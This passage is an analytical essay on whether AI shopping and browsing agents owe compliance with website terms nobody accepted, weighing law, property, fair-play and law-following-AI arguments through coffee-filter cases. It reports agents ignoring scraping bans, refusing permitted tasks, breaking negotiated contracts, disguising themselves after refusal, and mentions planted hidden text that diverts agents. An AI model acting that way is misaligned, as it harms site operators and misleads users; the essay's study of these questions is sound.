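American agency law similarly distinguishes silence from false denial. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a buyer may act for someone else without mentioning it. If she falsely denies it, knowing that the seller would have refused to deal with that person, the seller can cancel the contract. The rule doesn't fit browsing agents exactly, because it concerns a hidden customer, while here the customer's name is on the account and the helper is hidden.

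Developers can defend an agent's silence by comparing it to a personal shopper, since nobody would expect her to disclose her role. The strongest reason to disclose the agent anyway is the number of people a single trick could harm. A trick that fools the shopper harms one of the few households she works for, while a trick that fools Comet may work on everyone who uses it.

### What disclosure laws require

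Two American statutes address bots, but neither requires a shopping agent to identify itself to a shop. The *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) forbids people to circumvent a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchasing limits or ordering rules for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state officials can bring cases under it. Fines run up to $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review, which notes that the act covers some human conduct as well as bots.

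An agent that buys two tickets within the limit without saying it is an agent therefore complies with the BOTS Act, while a person who gets around the limit by hand may break it. The act makes a few posted website rules enforceable even against buyers who never agreed to them, but only where a technical control backs those rules. A block against AI agents might qualify if it enforced a posted rule about how buyers may order.

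California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to interact with another person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the section.

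An agent that orders a coffee filter will seldom meet these conditions. A shop may count as a "person", since the statute's definition includes legal entities, but an order that the user wants and pays for contains no deceptive content. The statute also defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, automated, and an account that the customer also uses by hand, as many do, may not fit that definition. An agent with its own account on a resale site would be more likely to meet the conditions if it posed as a human buyer and invented a competing offer to lower the seller's price.

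The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have gone much further. It would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure the bot identified itself as a bot at first contact, answered truthfully when asked whether it was human, and did not try to mislead anyone about this. Each violation could have cost $1,000. The bill stalled in committee on August 29, 2025. It covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, so it might not have applied to an agent that only clicks through a shop's pages.

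The AI AGENT Act, a federal bill, would deal directly with shopping agents. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Companies that provide agents would register with the FTC, and large platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, without favoring their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration. A platform could still revoke an agent's access in appropriate cases, but it would have to report refusals to the FTC.

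The bill would answer the developers' main objection by giving agents that identify themselves a right of entry. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office's summary of the June draft, says agents must make clear to websites that they have "valid authorization", so a shop would learn that a customer had sent the agent as well as that it was software. But Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill has agents enter through a separate channel and does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user, as Comet does.

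## Whether terms nobody accepted give a reason to comply

An agent that compares coffee filter prices on a shop's public pages, as in Case 1, probably breaks no law or contract, even if the shop's terms ban it. The visit could still be wrong, because people have moral reasons to do many things they never agreed to do, such as keeping their voices down in a library. Do a shop's terms give visitors such a reason when neither the user nor the developer has accepted them?

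A limit of one request per second may give visitors no new reason to comply, since they already shouldn't slow down a server that other people are using. A stronger claim is that visitors should follow a rule because the site's owner made it, whatever the rule requires. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent, and they have mostly argued about whether laws provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes the usual view that a person with a duty to obey the law has a reason to do what it requires, whatever she thinks of its merits, though stronger reasons can outweigh it.

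### The owner of the server

One argument for complying starts from property:

1. A shop's servers belong to the shop.
2. Owners may decide who uses their property and on what conditions.
3. A visitor who knows the conditions and ignores them uses the property without permission.
4. Using property without permission is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it.

If all four premises are true, an agent has some reason to follow any term it knows about, including a silly one.

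The argument from owning a server concerns entry, so it doesn't depend on owning everything on the server. LinkedIn did not own its members' profiles, and no shop owns the fact that a filter costs $28. Similarly, a gallery may close at five even if it has borrowed every painting.

The owner's freedom to set conditions is more open to dispute. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that a private company with power over other people's lawful conduct should restrict it only to address a concrete risk, and by the least restrictive means. They note that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which change how visitors receive a page even if the site operator objects. Defenders of owners can reply that a small shop has hardly any power over anyone. A café may ban laptops without proving that they do harm, because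 people who want to work can go elsewhere. The demand for a justification is more convincing when a shop is harder to avoid.

A public website doesn't cancel its terms by sending pages to anyone who requests them, even though this looks like permission, just as a shop doesn't cancel a sign on its door by leaving the door unlocked.

Suppose a hardware store puts up a sign that bans personal shoppers. A customer hires a woman to find a coffee filter, and she reads the sign, walks in anyway and checks the price. Her visit does the store no harm, and the owner would have welcomed her if she had been shopping for herself. Most people would probably still think that she should have respected the sign, or at least asked first.

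Small changes to the story change that judgment. If her customer is housebound and this is the only store in town, few people would blame her for going in. She has more reason to stay out if the owner put up the sign because personal shoppers had been blocking the aisles than if he did it because they kept noticing lower prices next door. If he kept the sign in a binder in the back office, she couldn't have known about it, so she has shown him no disrespect. The owner's wish therefore gives a visitor some reason to comply once she knows of it, but fairly ordinary reasons can outweigh it.

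According to LexisNexis, one of Amazon's stated reasons is that Comet interferes with the tailored shopping experience Amazon has curated over decades. This reason is hard to classify. A store owner may want customers to walk past his displays, but a customer who sends someone else to shop has chosen not to see them.

A terms link in a website's footer is much like the binder. *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent* (Barnett, 2011) describes property and contract law as drawing boundaries within which people can make their own choices. These boundaries prevent disputes only if people can locate them. A browsing agent could open the link on every visit, which a human visitor would rarely bother to do.

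### Terms that an agent could read

That possibility suggests another argument for complying:

1. People had an excuse for ignoring terms they hadn't read, because reading them took too long.
2. An agent can read the terms in seconds.
3. People lose an excuse when the reason for it disappears.

A user whose agent could have read the shop's ban would then no longer have ignorance as an excuse.

Barnett, a law professor at Georgetown, calls people "rationally ignorant" when the effort of learning the rules outweighs the risk of agreeing to a bad one. He was writing about the background rules of contract law, but the reasoning also fits website terms, which almost nobody reads. However, a user needs an excuse only if they had a duty to follow the shop's terms, and making those terms easier to read doesn't create that duty. The argument works better as a supplement to the one from ownership,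 because easier reading leaves fewer visitors who could not have known what the owner wanted.

It is also less certain than it seems that agents can read terms with little effort. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested agents built on six language models on 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping in their terms or in robots.txt. They asked each agent to scrape a site's landing page and counted it as compliant if it did not. When the request didn't mention terms, five of the six almost never complied, and the sixth, Grok, complied 11 percent of the time. Even agents that checked the terms or robots.txt usually scraped the page anyway. When the researchers pasted the full documents into the request, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each complied more than 70 percent of the time, but Alibaba's did so only 2.9 percent of the time.

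An agent may therefore open a document without acting on it. Agents also refused tasks that nothing prohibited. When told to ignore a site's terms, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 98.5 percent of the time on websites with no ban. The test is a limited guide to shopping because every request used the word "scrape", and newer models may do better. A supporter of the argument can also reply that the results show that agents comply poorly, not that reading terms is burdensome. If a developer could train its agents to understand terms, their failure to understand them is hardly an excuse.

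A harder problem is that about 30 percent of the websites in the study had protection against automated visitors that also blocked access to their terms. Imperial and colleagues had to open those terms by hand. An agent that respects such a block cannot find out what else the site operator wants, so its user can still claim not to have known the terms.

The last premise leaves out the burden of obeying. A user who learns of a ban may have to give up the cheapest filter, and if site operators knew that agents would read and follow every term, they could add rules that no human visitor would put up with. These burdens are a good reason to give some terms little weight, but they don't justify refusing to look at them.

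### A term hidden from people

Suppose a shop puts a sentence on its website in white letters on a white background. People can't see it, but an agent that works from the page's text receives it. The shop might use the sentence to ask agents to wait two seconds between requests, or to state that anyone who sends an agent gives up the right to return the filter.

The agent has a reason to wait the two seconds, because the request concerns software, software can act on it, and the user loses almost nothing. Similarly, a height limit on a bridge matters to truck drivers even if no pedestrian ever notices it. The sentence about returns gives the agent no such reason, because the shop is trying to take something from the user while hiding this from them. It makes no difference that the agent read the sentence, since the shop could have told the user directly.

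White text is a poor way to make even a reasonable request, because attackers use the same trick to divert agents. Sites usually put instructions for software in robots.txt, but developers disagree about whether the file applies to an agent acting for a user. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the file's rules "may not apply" to page visits a user starts, while Anthropic says its bots respect the file and makes no exception for such visits. Anthropic's position fits the bridge example better, since the rules are addressed to software regardless of who sent it. OpenAI could answer that many site operators wrote their files with search engines in mind and had no view about a customer's agent.

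Of the 1,626 websites with a ban in the study by Imperial and colleagues, 1,024 had it only in their terms of service and 101 only in robots.txt. An agent that checked only robots.txt would have missed almost two-thirds of the bans.

### The same choice a million times

One shopper's agent that breaks a limit on requests may do no harm, but its developer is in a different position:

1. A single visit by an agent rarely harms a website.
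2. A developer's decision about how its agents treat a term affects all the visits they make.
3. Millions of visits can do harm that one visit doesn't.
4. Whoever chooses a policy is responsible for its overall effects.

A developer can then have a reason to follow a term even if none of its users does.

Some single agents do cause trouble, such as one that checks a price every minute for a month. That doesn't weaken the argument, since the user of such an agent already has an ordinary reason to slow it down. Users choose their agents' tasks, but the developer's software usually determines how fast an agent requests pages and whether it stops when a site is overloaded.

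The evidence of harm is mixed. Visits triggered by users' requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). Pattison and colleagues have heard from site operators that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. But they also cite an estimate that bots collecting training data produced as much as 32 times the traffic of users' agents at the 2025 peak. Site operators who complain about AI traffic may therefore be complaining mainly about those bots, though the growth of agents' visits could change that.

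Agents can burden a site's volunteers as well as its servers. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia pages and wrote new ones until volunteers noticed and banned it. One such agent is a small nuisance, but a few hundred could take up all the time of the volunteers who review edits, even if the agents added little load to Wikipedia's servers.

The claim that people are responsible for the effects of a whole policy resembles the question "What if everyone did that?" That test can count against harmless acts, such as going to a café at noon, which would cause trouble if everyone in town did it. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) discusses a public radio listener who gives less than the station requests. The station would close if every listener did the same, but Klosko doubts that this makes the listener's conduct unfair, because people could live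 without the station and may not think it is worth the amount requested.

A developer can't use this defense so easily. The radio listener is asking about something that probably won't happen, while a developer with ten million users knows its agents will all behave in much the same way. The argument therefore applies strongly to developers, but only where the combined visits would do real harm. If slowing the agents down would prevent that harm, the developer has no further reason to keep them away.

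### Fair play and free pages

Many websites give away their pages and earn money by showing advertisements beside them. An agent can take the contents and leave its user with no advertisements to look at. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a principle in 1955 that might make this unfair. When people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. John Rawls later called the resulting duty the duty of fair play. Applied to a website, the argument runs:

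1. Visitors to an ad-funded site take part in a shared scheme, in which they put up with advertisements and everyone gets free pages.
2. A user whose agent skips the advertisements takes the benefit without the burden.
3. People who benefit from such a scheme owe the others a fair share of its burdens.

The user should therefore accept the advertisements or stay away.

The best-known objection is to the last premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts Robert Nozick's example of 365 neighbors who set up a public address system. Each has an assigned day for playing records, reading the news and telling stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, but you never agreed to take part. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you don't have to give up your day, because people can't put you in their debt by giving you benefits you didn't ask for.

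Nozick's example doesn't fit a website well, because the broadcasts reach you whether you want them or not, while an agent fetches a page. The philosopher John Simmons distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it, and a user who asks for the page has accepted it. Klosko's closest example is a potluck dinner. A guest who eats without bringing a dish does wrong, because she could have stayed at home. If she would rather play the cello than bring a dish, she needs the organizers to agree, since they are offering something she is free to refuse. Tosi, in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, also holds that people must repay a cooperative scheme by following its rules.

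It is more doubtful that visitors to a website form a scheme at all. Simmons holds that people must know that others' cooperation provides the benefit, and he thinks citizens commonly see public services as something they buy from the state. Visitors to Amazon's website probably see its advertisements similarly, as the company's business and not as a sacrifice by other shoppers. A scheme is more plausible on a small forum whose members answer one another's questions and put up with advertisements to keep it running.

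Not every agent's user escapes the burden, either. Someone who uses an agent to buy a filter from Amazon still pays for it, and Amazon normally earns money on the sale. In its reply to Amazon, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity accused the company of wanting to influence purchases with "upsells and confusing offers". If those are what the agent avoids, its user isn't avoiding a fair share of the burden. A review site that earns nothing unless people see its page has a much better complaint. Pattison and colleagues would answer that ad blockers are legal and have the same effect, but legal acts can be unfair, and someone who uses an ad blocker on a struggling review site may be free riding too.

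*terms.txt* (2026) reports that the largest AI platforms fetch thousands of pages for each visitor they send back, which helps explain why site operators have begun to refuse agents. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements on new websites. A site operator could instead charge for access. *terms.txt* proposes a file in which a site lists a price and other conditions for each use of its pages by software, and an agent could pay or decline. A user whose agent declined and took the page anyway would be much like the guest who eats at the potluck without bringing a dish.

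### Duties that nobody took on

The case against complying often starts with the missing promise:

1. A duty to follow a private company's rules has to come from some voluntary act, such as a promise.
2. A user who has not accepted the terms has performed no such act.

On this argument, the user owes the shop nothing under its terms.

Charles Fried's *Contract as Promise* (1981) defended the moral importance of promises, arguing, as Barnett explains, that people can impose obligations on themselves where none existed before. Someone who makes a promise deliberately uses a shared convention that gives another person moral grounds to expect what was promised. Breaking the promise abuses a confidence that the promisor "was free to invite or not". A user who sends an agent to look up a price has not invited the shop's confidence and so cannot abuse it.

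Barnett thinks promises are the wrong foundation for contract law. A person who says yes while privately meaning no is usually bound, and Fried had to explain this by principles other than promising. Barnett bases contracts on consent, which he defines as a manifested intention to be legally bound. Consent therefore depends on what a person communicates to the other side, whatever they privately intend. The two theories could disagree about someone who clicks "I agree" without meaning to promise anything, but they agree about Case 1, where the only thing communicated to the shop is a request for a page.

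Reading a public page doesn't normally communicate agreement to anything, although a court treated requests as acceptance when Verio's robot kept returning to a source whose terms Verio knew. If every known condition became binding as soon as someone read the next page, a visitor couldn't look at a price while declining the shop's other terms.

The first premise faces a stronger objection. People have many duties they never chose, including duties not to deceive others or damage their property. David Estlund goes further, arguing that a refusal to accept someone's authority can be void if it was wrong to refuse. For example, a hospital might limit how often software may check its appointment page because heavier traffic would stop patients from booking. On Estlund's view, a developer that wrongly refused this limit would be bound as if it had accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy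 mentions the doubt that such a duty might come directly from whatever made the refusal wrong. That seems right in the hospital's case, since a developer should not stop patients from booking even if it never accepted the limit.

Without a promise, there is therefore no general duty to do what the shop's terms require, but duties that exist for other reasons remain. The lack of a promise also can't settle what a site's silence means. *Contract Law, Default Rules, and the Philosophy of Promising* argues that theories based on liberty or on keeping one's word can't supply the background rules of contract law. Such theories probably can't determine whether agents may enter a website until its operator objects, or only after an invitation, either. That choice depends on the likely effects of each rule.

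### Rules that companies write for the public

Margaret Jane Radin, a law professor, criticizes standard terms for a different reason. She calls them boilerplate, a word that Kim, in *Boilerplate and Consent*, traces to the rigid metal of steam boilers, because the customer can't alter them. A chapter title in Radin (2013), in *Boilerplate*, describes companies as replacing the law of the state with the "law" of the firm. Her criticism suggests this argument:

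1. Rules that limit the public's freedom should come from a body that answers to the public.
2. Website terms limit the public's freedom, but companies write them alone.
3. People have no duty to obey someone who makes such rules without authority.

Clubs, landlords and libraries make rules without holding elections, and people generally accept this as legitimate. Someone who dislikes a club's rules can usually join another club, but alternatives are harder to find on the web. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,895 of the most visited English-language sites and found that 86 percent explicitly banned scraping. Many of these sites made that decision separately, but some power is clearly concentrated. More than 20 percent of the web uses Cloudflare, a company that protects sites from unwanted traffic, so its default settings determine the initial terms for software on many new sites.

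The second premise fits some terms much better than others. Radin is especially concerned about clauses that remove people's right to a legal remedy and, she says, leave them in "quasi-anarchy". A shop that bans agents only declines to serve customers in a particular way and leaves their right to sue intact, which is a much smaller use of power. A ban on recording prices is closer to legislation, because it tries to stop people from using facts that the shop has shown to everyone.

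Even rules from someone without authority can be worth following. If a resident paints a crosswalk on a dangerous street without permission, drivers should still stop for people using it. Radin's argument shows that a company's word alone gives little reason to obey a term, but if the term sets a limit that protects a server or another customer, that protection is a reason to comply.

### By hand or with a tool

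Perplexity's main defense is that an agent does only what its user could do:

1. The user may open the shop's public pages and compare prices by hand.
2. The agent is a tool that the user employs to do the same thing.
3. Using a tool doesn't make a permitted act wrong.

A shop could also try to forbid people from comparing prices by hand, but few would think a visitor wronged the shop by remembering a price. The other two premises need more defense.

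Pattison and colleagues argue that a delegate needs no permission of her own because she uses the permission of the person who sent her. In medicine, a relative who decides for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the relative also blocks the patient. One objection is that businesses often forbid delegation, as when a gym doesn't let a member send a friend to use the pool in her place. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets a swim she would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent gets no private benefit from reading a page.

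The answer is right about the software but leaves out the developer, which may earn a subscription fee from the visit and may receive a copy of the page. Pattison and colleagues do say that an agent exceeds its user's authority if it also collects training data for its developer. The comparison with a tool is therefore strongest when the developer gets only payment for the service from the visit, as a browser company might.

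In an earlier stage of the *Sandvig* case, a court compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes, as the ACLU points out in its brief for Perplexity. The comparison works for an agent that opens 30 pages so its user doesn't have to. It works less well for an agent that records every price on the site each minute, which can affect the site in ways that a person's browsing does not. The argument that a tool leaves the act unchanged can still hold if it covers only visits of roughly the size that a person might make.

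On some websites, it also matters that people take part themselves. Sending an agent to comfort the other members of an online grief support group, for example, is different from comforting them oneself. Pattison and colleagues accept that operators may reserve such spaces for people, but want any operator claiming this exception to justify it.

### Comparison shopping, journalism and research

A further argument against complying looks at what obedience would do to the web:

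1. If agents obeyed every term, dominant sites could use their terms to stop comparison shopping, journalism and research.
2. The public would lose something valuable.
3. Nobody has a duty to support a practice that does the public so much harm.

The ACLU's brief, which the Knight First Amendment Institute joined, gives examples of platforms resisting outside study. Researchers at New York University offered Facebook users a browser extension that let them share the political advertisements they saw. Meta threatened legal action, citing its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission later said the agreement did not prevent Meta from making exceptions for good-faith research. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the center scraped posts to study hate speech and misinformation.

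A survey of 167 academics and other researchers found that they had diverted, stalled or canceled more than 100 studies of X, according to the brief. More than half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from the company over their findings or data. These are researchers' own accounts, and they concern lawsuits rather than software that refuses to breach a site's terms. But an agent that always obeys those terms could have a greater effect, because it takes away the researcher's choice to go ahead with a study despite the risk of a lawsuit.

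Site operators could avoid this by giving researchers permission, and some might, but an operator with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. An operator's own reports may not be a good substitute. The brief describes a Meta report that named an obscure site linked to former football players as Facebook's most viewed page. The New York Times found that an earlier version had named a news story about a death allegedly linked to a COVID-19 vaccine.

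The claim of public benefit also needs limits. Anyone who collects personal data can call it research, and a volunteer who shares a Facebook feed may expose data about friends who didn't consent. The Knight Institute's own proposal for a legal safe harbor covers only research that protects privacy and serves the public interest. A similar limit would answer most of the objection without letting a platform decide who may study it.

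A person buying a coffee filter can't directly rely on a journalist's reasons, since no public scandal depends on the price of one filter. But shoppers have a smaller public reason of their own, because shops have to compete harder when customers can compare prices easily. This supports letting agents compare prices in general, even though no single comparison matters much. It does not support breaking a limit on requests, since agents can usually compare prices without exceeding it.

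### Which terms keep some force

Among terms that nobody accepted, limits on load give the strongest reason to comply. A site operator can see how busy its servers are, and a visitor can't, so an agent should usually trust a stated limit of one request per second even if the site seems fast. But if a shop allowed its own agent thousands of requests an hour and a rival's agent one a day, it would be hard to believe that the rival's limit was about load.

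Terms that protect the privacy of third parties also give a reason to comply when nobody has accepted them, because the people they protect have no part in the visit. If a dating site bans agents from collecting profiles, the reason to comply comes mainly from the site's members, so it applies even to a user who never accepted the ban. The site's operator therefore can't remove the objection to collecting the profiles just by selling them.

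A security term gives a reason to comply when it addresses a real danger. A shop may reasonably ask an agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a delivery address, since planted text could trick the agent into sending parcels to a thief. Pattison and colleagues propose a test that helps to separate such terms from pretexts. They ask whether a restriction serves its stated aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether its harms outweigh its benefits. A total ban on agents would probably fail this test if customer confirmation were enough to prevent the danger.

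Bans on comparing prices or using a rival's agent mostly protect the operator from competition, so they give little reason to comply if nobody accepted them. Terms that charge visitors a fee or take away their legal rights give even less reason if the visitor has never seen them. An operator that wants payment for its pages can state a price before the agent retrieves them.

An unexplained ban on agents is like the sign in the hardware store. If the agent knows of the ban and another shop sells the same filter for the same price, the owner's wish is reason enough to buy from the other shop. If most people can hardly avoid the shop, and the agent wants only to read a few public prices, the user's interest in comparing them will usually outweigh the owner's wish.

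## Which rule about terms an agent should follow

A developer has to decide how its agent will treat website terms before knowing which shops the agent will visit. A fixed rule makes the agent's behavior easier to test, and easier for users and site operators to predict, than leaving each decision to the model's judgment. One proposed rule starts from the law.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even ones a user orders. Such an agent stays loyal to its user within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user's interests. A henchman may still obey most laws, but only to avoid trouble, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

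The idea resembles the law on human agents. An employee has no duty to follow an order that could expose her to a criminal or civil penalty, and if she follows an unlawful order anyway, she is personally liable. An AI agent faces no such penalty, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design it to refuse unlawful orders.

This comparison supports refusing crimes and torts better than refusing breaches of contract. If a man tells his assistant to break his lease, he is in breach and she normally isn't, because she never signed it. A browsing agent that uses an online shop in a way that breaks terms its user accepted is in much the same position.

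It is also unclear whether an AI agent can break the law at all. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that the law imposes duties only on persons, so telling an AI agent to follow the law is currently like telling a cow to follow it. The longer paper proposes new laws that would give AI agents duties but not rights. In the meantime, it treats an agent as breaking the law if a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking it.

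O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law. They don't ask agents to obey every law, and they think such a duty might be too burdensome. Their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure when the law should require other agents to be designed this way. An agent that buys coffee filters is far from the cases that worry them most. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, restates their proposal as a general obligation to comply with the law, which makes its scope sound more settled than it is.

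Their treatment of contracts is open to interpretation. They list breach of contract among the violations of law that people can commit by computer. In one of their examples, an agent joins a group on Discord, a chat service, under a false name and extorts $90,000 in cryptocurrency from a 16-year-old. The footnotes list the breach of Discord's terms as a likely violation of law, alongside extortion and money laundering. But the example doesn't settle whether the breach alone should have stopped the agent, because the extortion was reason enough to stop.

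They define breaking the law as acting against "duties imposed by law", which doesn't settle whether breaching a shop's terms counts either. A user's duty to keep those terms comes from the user's own promise, but the law enforces it.

### Whether a breach of terms should count

A user who clicked "I agree" made a promise that a court may enforce. If agents could ignore such promises, people could escape them by handing the task to software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that debates about controlling AI focus too much on legislation and too little on contracts, which already govern the details of most economic activity. A contract can set how often an agent may check a shop's prices and who pays if it orders the wrong filter, which no general statute does.

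Including contracts might also make them cheaper to enforce, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest in a footnote. Shops wouldn't sue over one filter, so they rely on customers to keep their word. A shop that could trust agents to follow its conditions might have less reason to block all agents.

Some evidence suggests that agents won't keep promises without an incentive. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then had to carry them out. They broke the contracts when it was convenient, even though reliable commitments would have secured the gains from trade. The paper concludes that contracts between agents will need institutional incentives, because users may also profit when their agents cheat. However, a negotiated contract is very different from terms linked in a website's footer, so the result can't show how agents would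 treat terms their users accepted years ago.

The main argument against including terms is that a shop's lawyers write them alone. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a developer's own values partly because elected representatives enact it and independent courts interpret it. Supporters can reply that contract law is publicly made even if the terms are privately written, but this justifies obeying only the terms a court would enforce. A shop's terms may include a void penalty or a hidden subscription, and an agent that obeyed them all would give the shop more than a court would.

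Strict obedience can also change a rule's effect. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a meeting of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge, England. Participants compared automated compliance to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. Rules that nobody meant to apply strictly would start to matter. Participants also asked whether an agent should follow a rule's wording or its purpose. This choice is important for website terms, because an agent that followed only the wording of a ban on copying, such as LinkedIn's, might refuse to open any page.

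A shop can also forgive a breach of its own terms. It may have meant its ban for scrapers and be glad to sell a filter to a customer's agent. An agent that always refuses to breach terms gives the shop no chance to allow the purchase, and the shop may not learn that it lost a sale.

### Breaking a promise and paying for it

Some lawyers and economists think that breaking a contract isn't always wrong. They call a breach efficient when the person who breaks the contract gains enough to pay for the other side's loss and still come out ahead. On this view, people may choose to pay damages instead of keeping a contract, but they have no such choice about obeying criminal law. A law-following agent could then break a shop's terms on its user's instructions and still refuse to commit theft.

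Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, took a similar view in an 1897 lecture, where he described the duty to keep a contract as a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on the same lecture for their henchman, which resembles Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to act as if the law imposes real obligations. Someone who accepts that for criminal law can still think that a contract obliges you to perform or pay damages.

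Suppose an agent saves its user $8 worth of time, and the shop loses $7 in advertising revenue because no customer saw its pages. The user could pay the shop $7 and keep $1, so the breach is efficient. But in practice the user will keep all $8, because the shop won't sue over $7 and may not know that an agent made the purchase.

If efficient breach excuses any agents, it excuses only those that shops can recognize. In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal philosopher David Luban, who distinguishes Holmes's bad man from a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs attempts to collect. When an agent breaks a ban openly, the shop can bill its user or close the account, but both are harder if the agent passes as an ordinary browser.

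### Five rules and four cases

A developer could choose among at least five rules for an agent. The agent could obey every term a site posts. It could obey only the terms that bind its user, as a law-following agent would if the law included contracts. It could refuse only to commit crimes. It could use a site until the operator refuses it individually, through a letter to its developer or a technical block. Or it could warn the user about any objection it knows of and let the user decide.

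The table applies each rule to the user who wants a coffee filter.

| Rule | Case 1: compares prices on public pages | Case 2: buys through an account whose terms ban agents | Case 3: buys after a letter to the developer | Case 4: buys by getting past a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every posted term | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Obey terms that bind the user | Goes ahead | Stops | Stops | Stops |
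| Refuse only crimes | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stop when refused individually | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stops | Stops |
| Warn the user and ask | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks | Asks |

In Case 1, only an agent that obeys every posted term stops. It would have to open and interpret each shop's legal terms before looking at a price, and it would often have to leave because most popular websites ban scraping. An agent that warns its user goes ahead because it hasn't opened the terms and has nothing to report, but if it opened them, it would have to ask the user.

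The rules differ most in Case 2, where the user has accepted a ban on agents. An agent that respects binding terms stops, while one that waits for an individual refusal goes ahead because the shop has never objected to it in particular. Supporters of binding terms can say that a small shop shouldn't have to write to every developer when its customers have already promised not to send agents. Supporters of individual refusal can reply that a letter or block shows what the shop wants now, while its lawyers may have simply copied an old clause from another site.

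Waiting for a refusal is fair only if the shop has a real chance to refuse. A shop can't block an agent it can't distinguish from a person, and it can't write to a developer whose product it hasn't noticed. A developer that adopts this rule should therefore make its agent identify itself, because otherwise the rule lets the agent go nearly everywhere.

In Case 3, whether the purchase could be a crime depends on who the visitor is. An agent that refuses only crimes might therefore buy the filter when running on the user's laptop, relying on the Ninth Circuit's ruling about Comet, but refuse when running on the developer's server. Case 4 raises the same uncertainty.

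An agent that refuses only to commit crimes can also do some plainly harmful things. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may not be adequate for actions that become damaging only at an AI system's speed or scale. Checking a small shop's price every second may be one such action. An agent that obeys only binding terms would also be free to do this if its user never accepted the shop's limit on requests.

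Asking the user whether to break a site's terms respects their freedom to take a risk, which matters to a journalist who has good reason to do so. Ordinary shoppers may click through the question without reading it. Asking also gives the user a decision that isn't entirely theirs. A shop that objects to an agent addresses its letter to the developer, and a user who has never seen the letter can't answer it on the developer's behalf. It is also dishonest for an agent to disguise itself after a shop has turned it away, even if the user approves.

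### One purchase under uncertainty

An agent that obeys only binding terms needs to know which terms are binding. Suppose that in Case 2 the user opened the account years ago, and the shop later added its ban on agents through an email the user may not have received. If the agent doesn't make the purchase, the user will buy the filter by hand.

The agent could compare the value of the task with the expected cost of a breach:

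net value = V − p × (U + S)

V is the value of the task, p is the chance that the ban binds, U is what a breach would cost the user, and S is what it would cost the shop. For illustration, suppose V is $8 worth of saved time, U is $10 (a 2 percent chance that the shop closes an account worth $500 to the user), and S is $7 in lost advertising.

| Chance that the ban binds | Value of the task | Expected cost to the user | Expected cost to the shop | Net value |
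|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.00 | $1.00 | $0.70 | $6.30 |
| 60% | $8.00 | $6.00 | $4.20 | −$2.20 |

The agent should buy the filter at 10 percent and leave the purchase to the user at 60 percent. The answer changes at 8 ÷ 17, or about 47 percent.

A henchman would ignore the shop's loss. At a 60 percent chance, it would weigh $8 against the user's expected cost of $6 and go ahead, as it would at any chance below 80 percent. Between 47 and 80 percent, the agent's choice therefore depends on whether it counts harm to anyone but its user.

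The agent may do better to find out more than to guess. If it could learn for certain whether the ban binds, it would buy the filter only when the ban does not. When the chance of a binding ban is 10 percent, that policy is worth 90 percent of $8, or $7.20, which is 90 cents more than going ahead without knowing. At 60 percent it is worth $3.20, while stopping is worth nothing. The agent would need a court ruling to be certain, but it could reduce its uncertainty by asking whether the user remembers the email.

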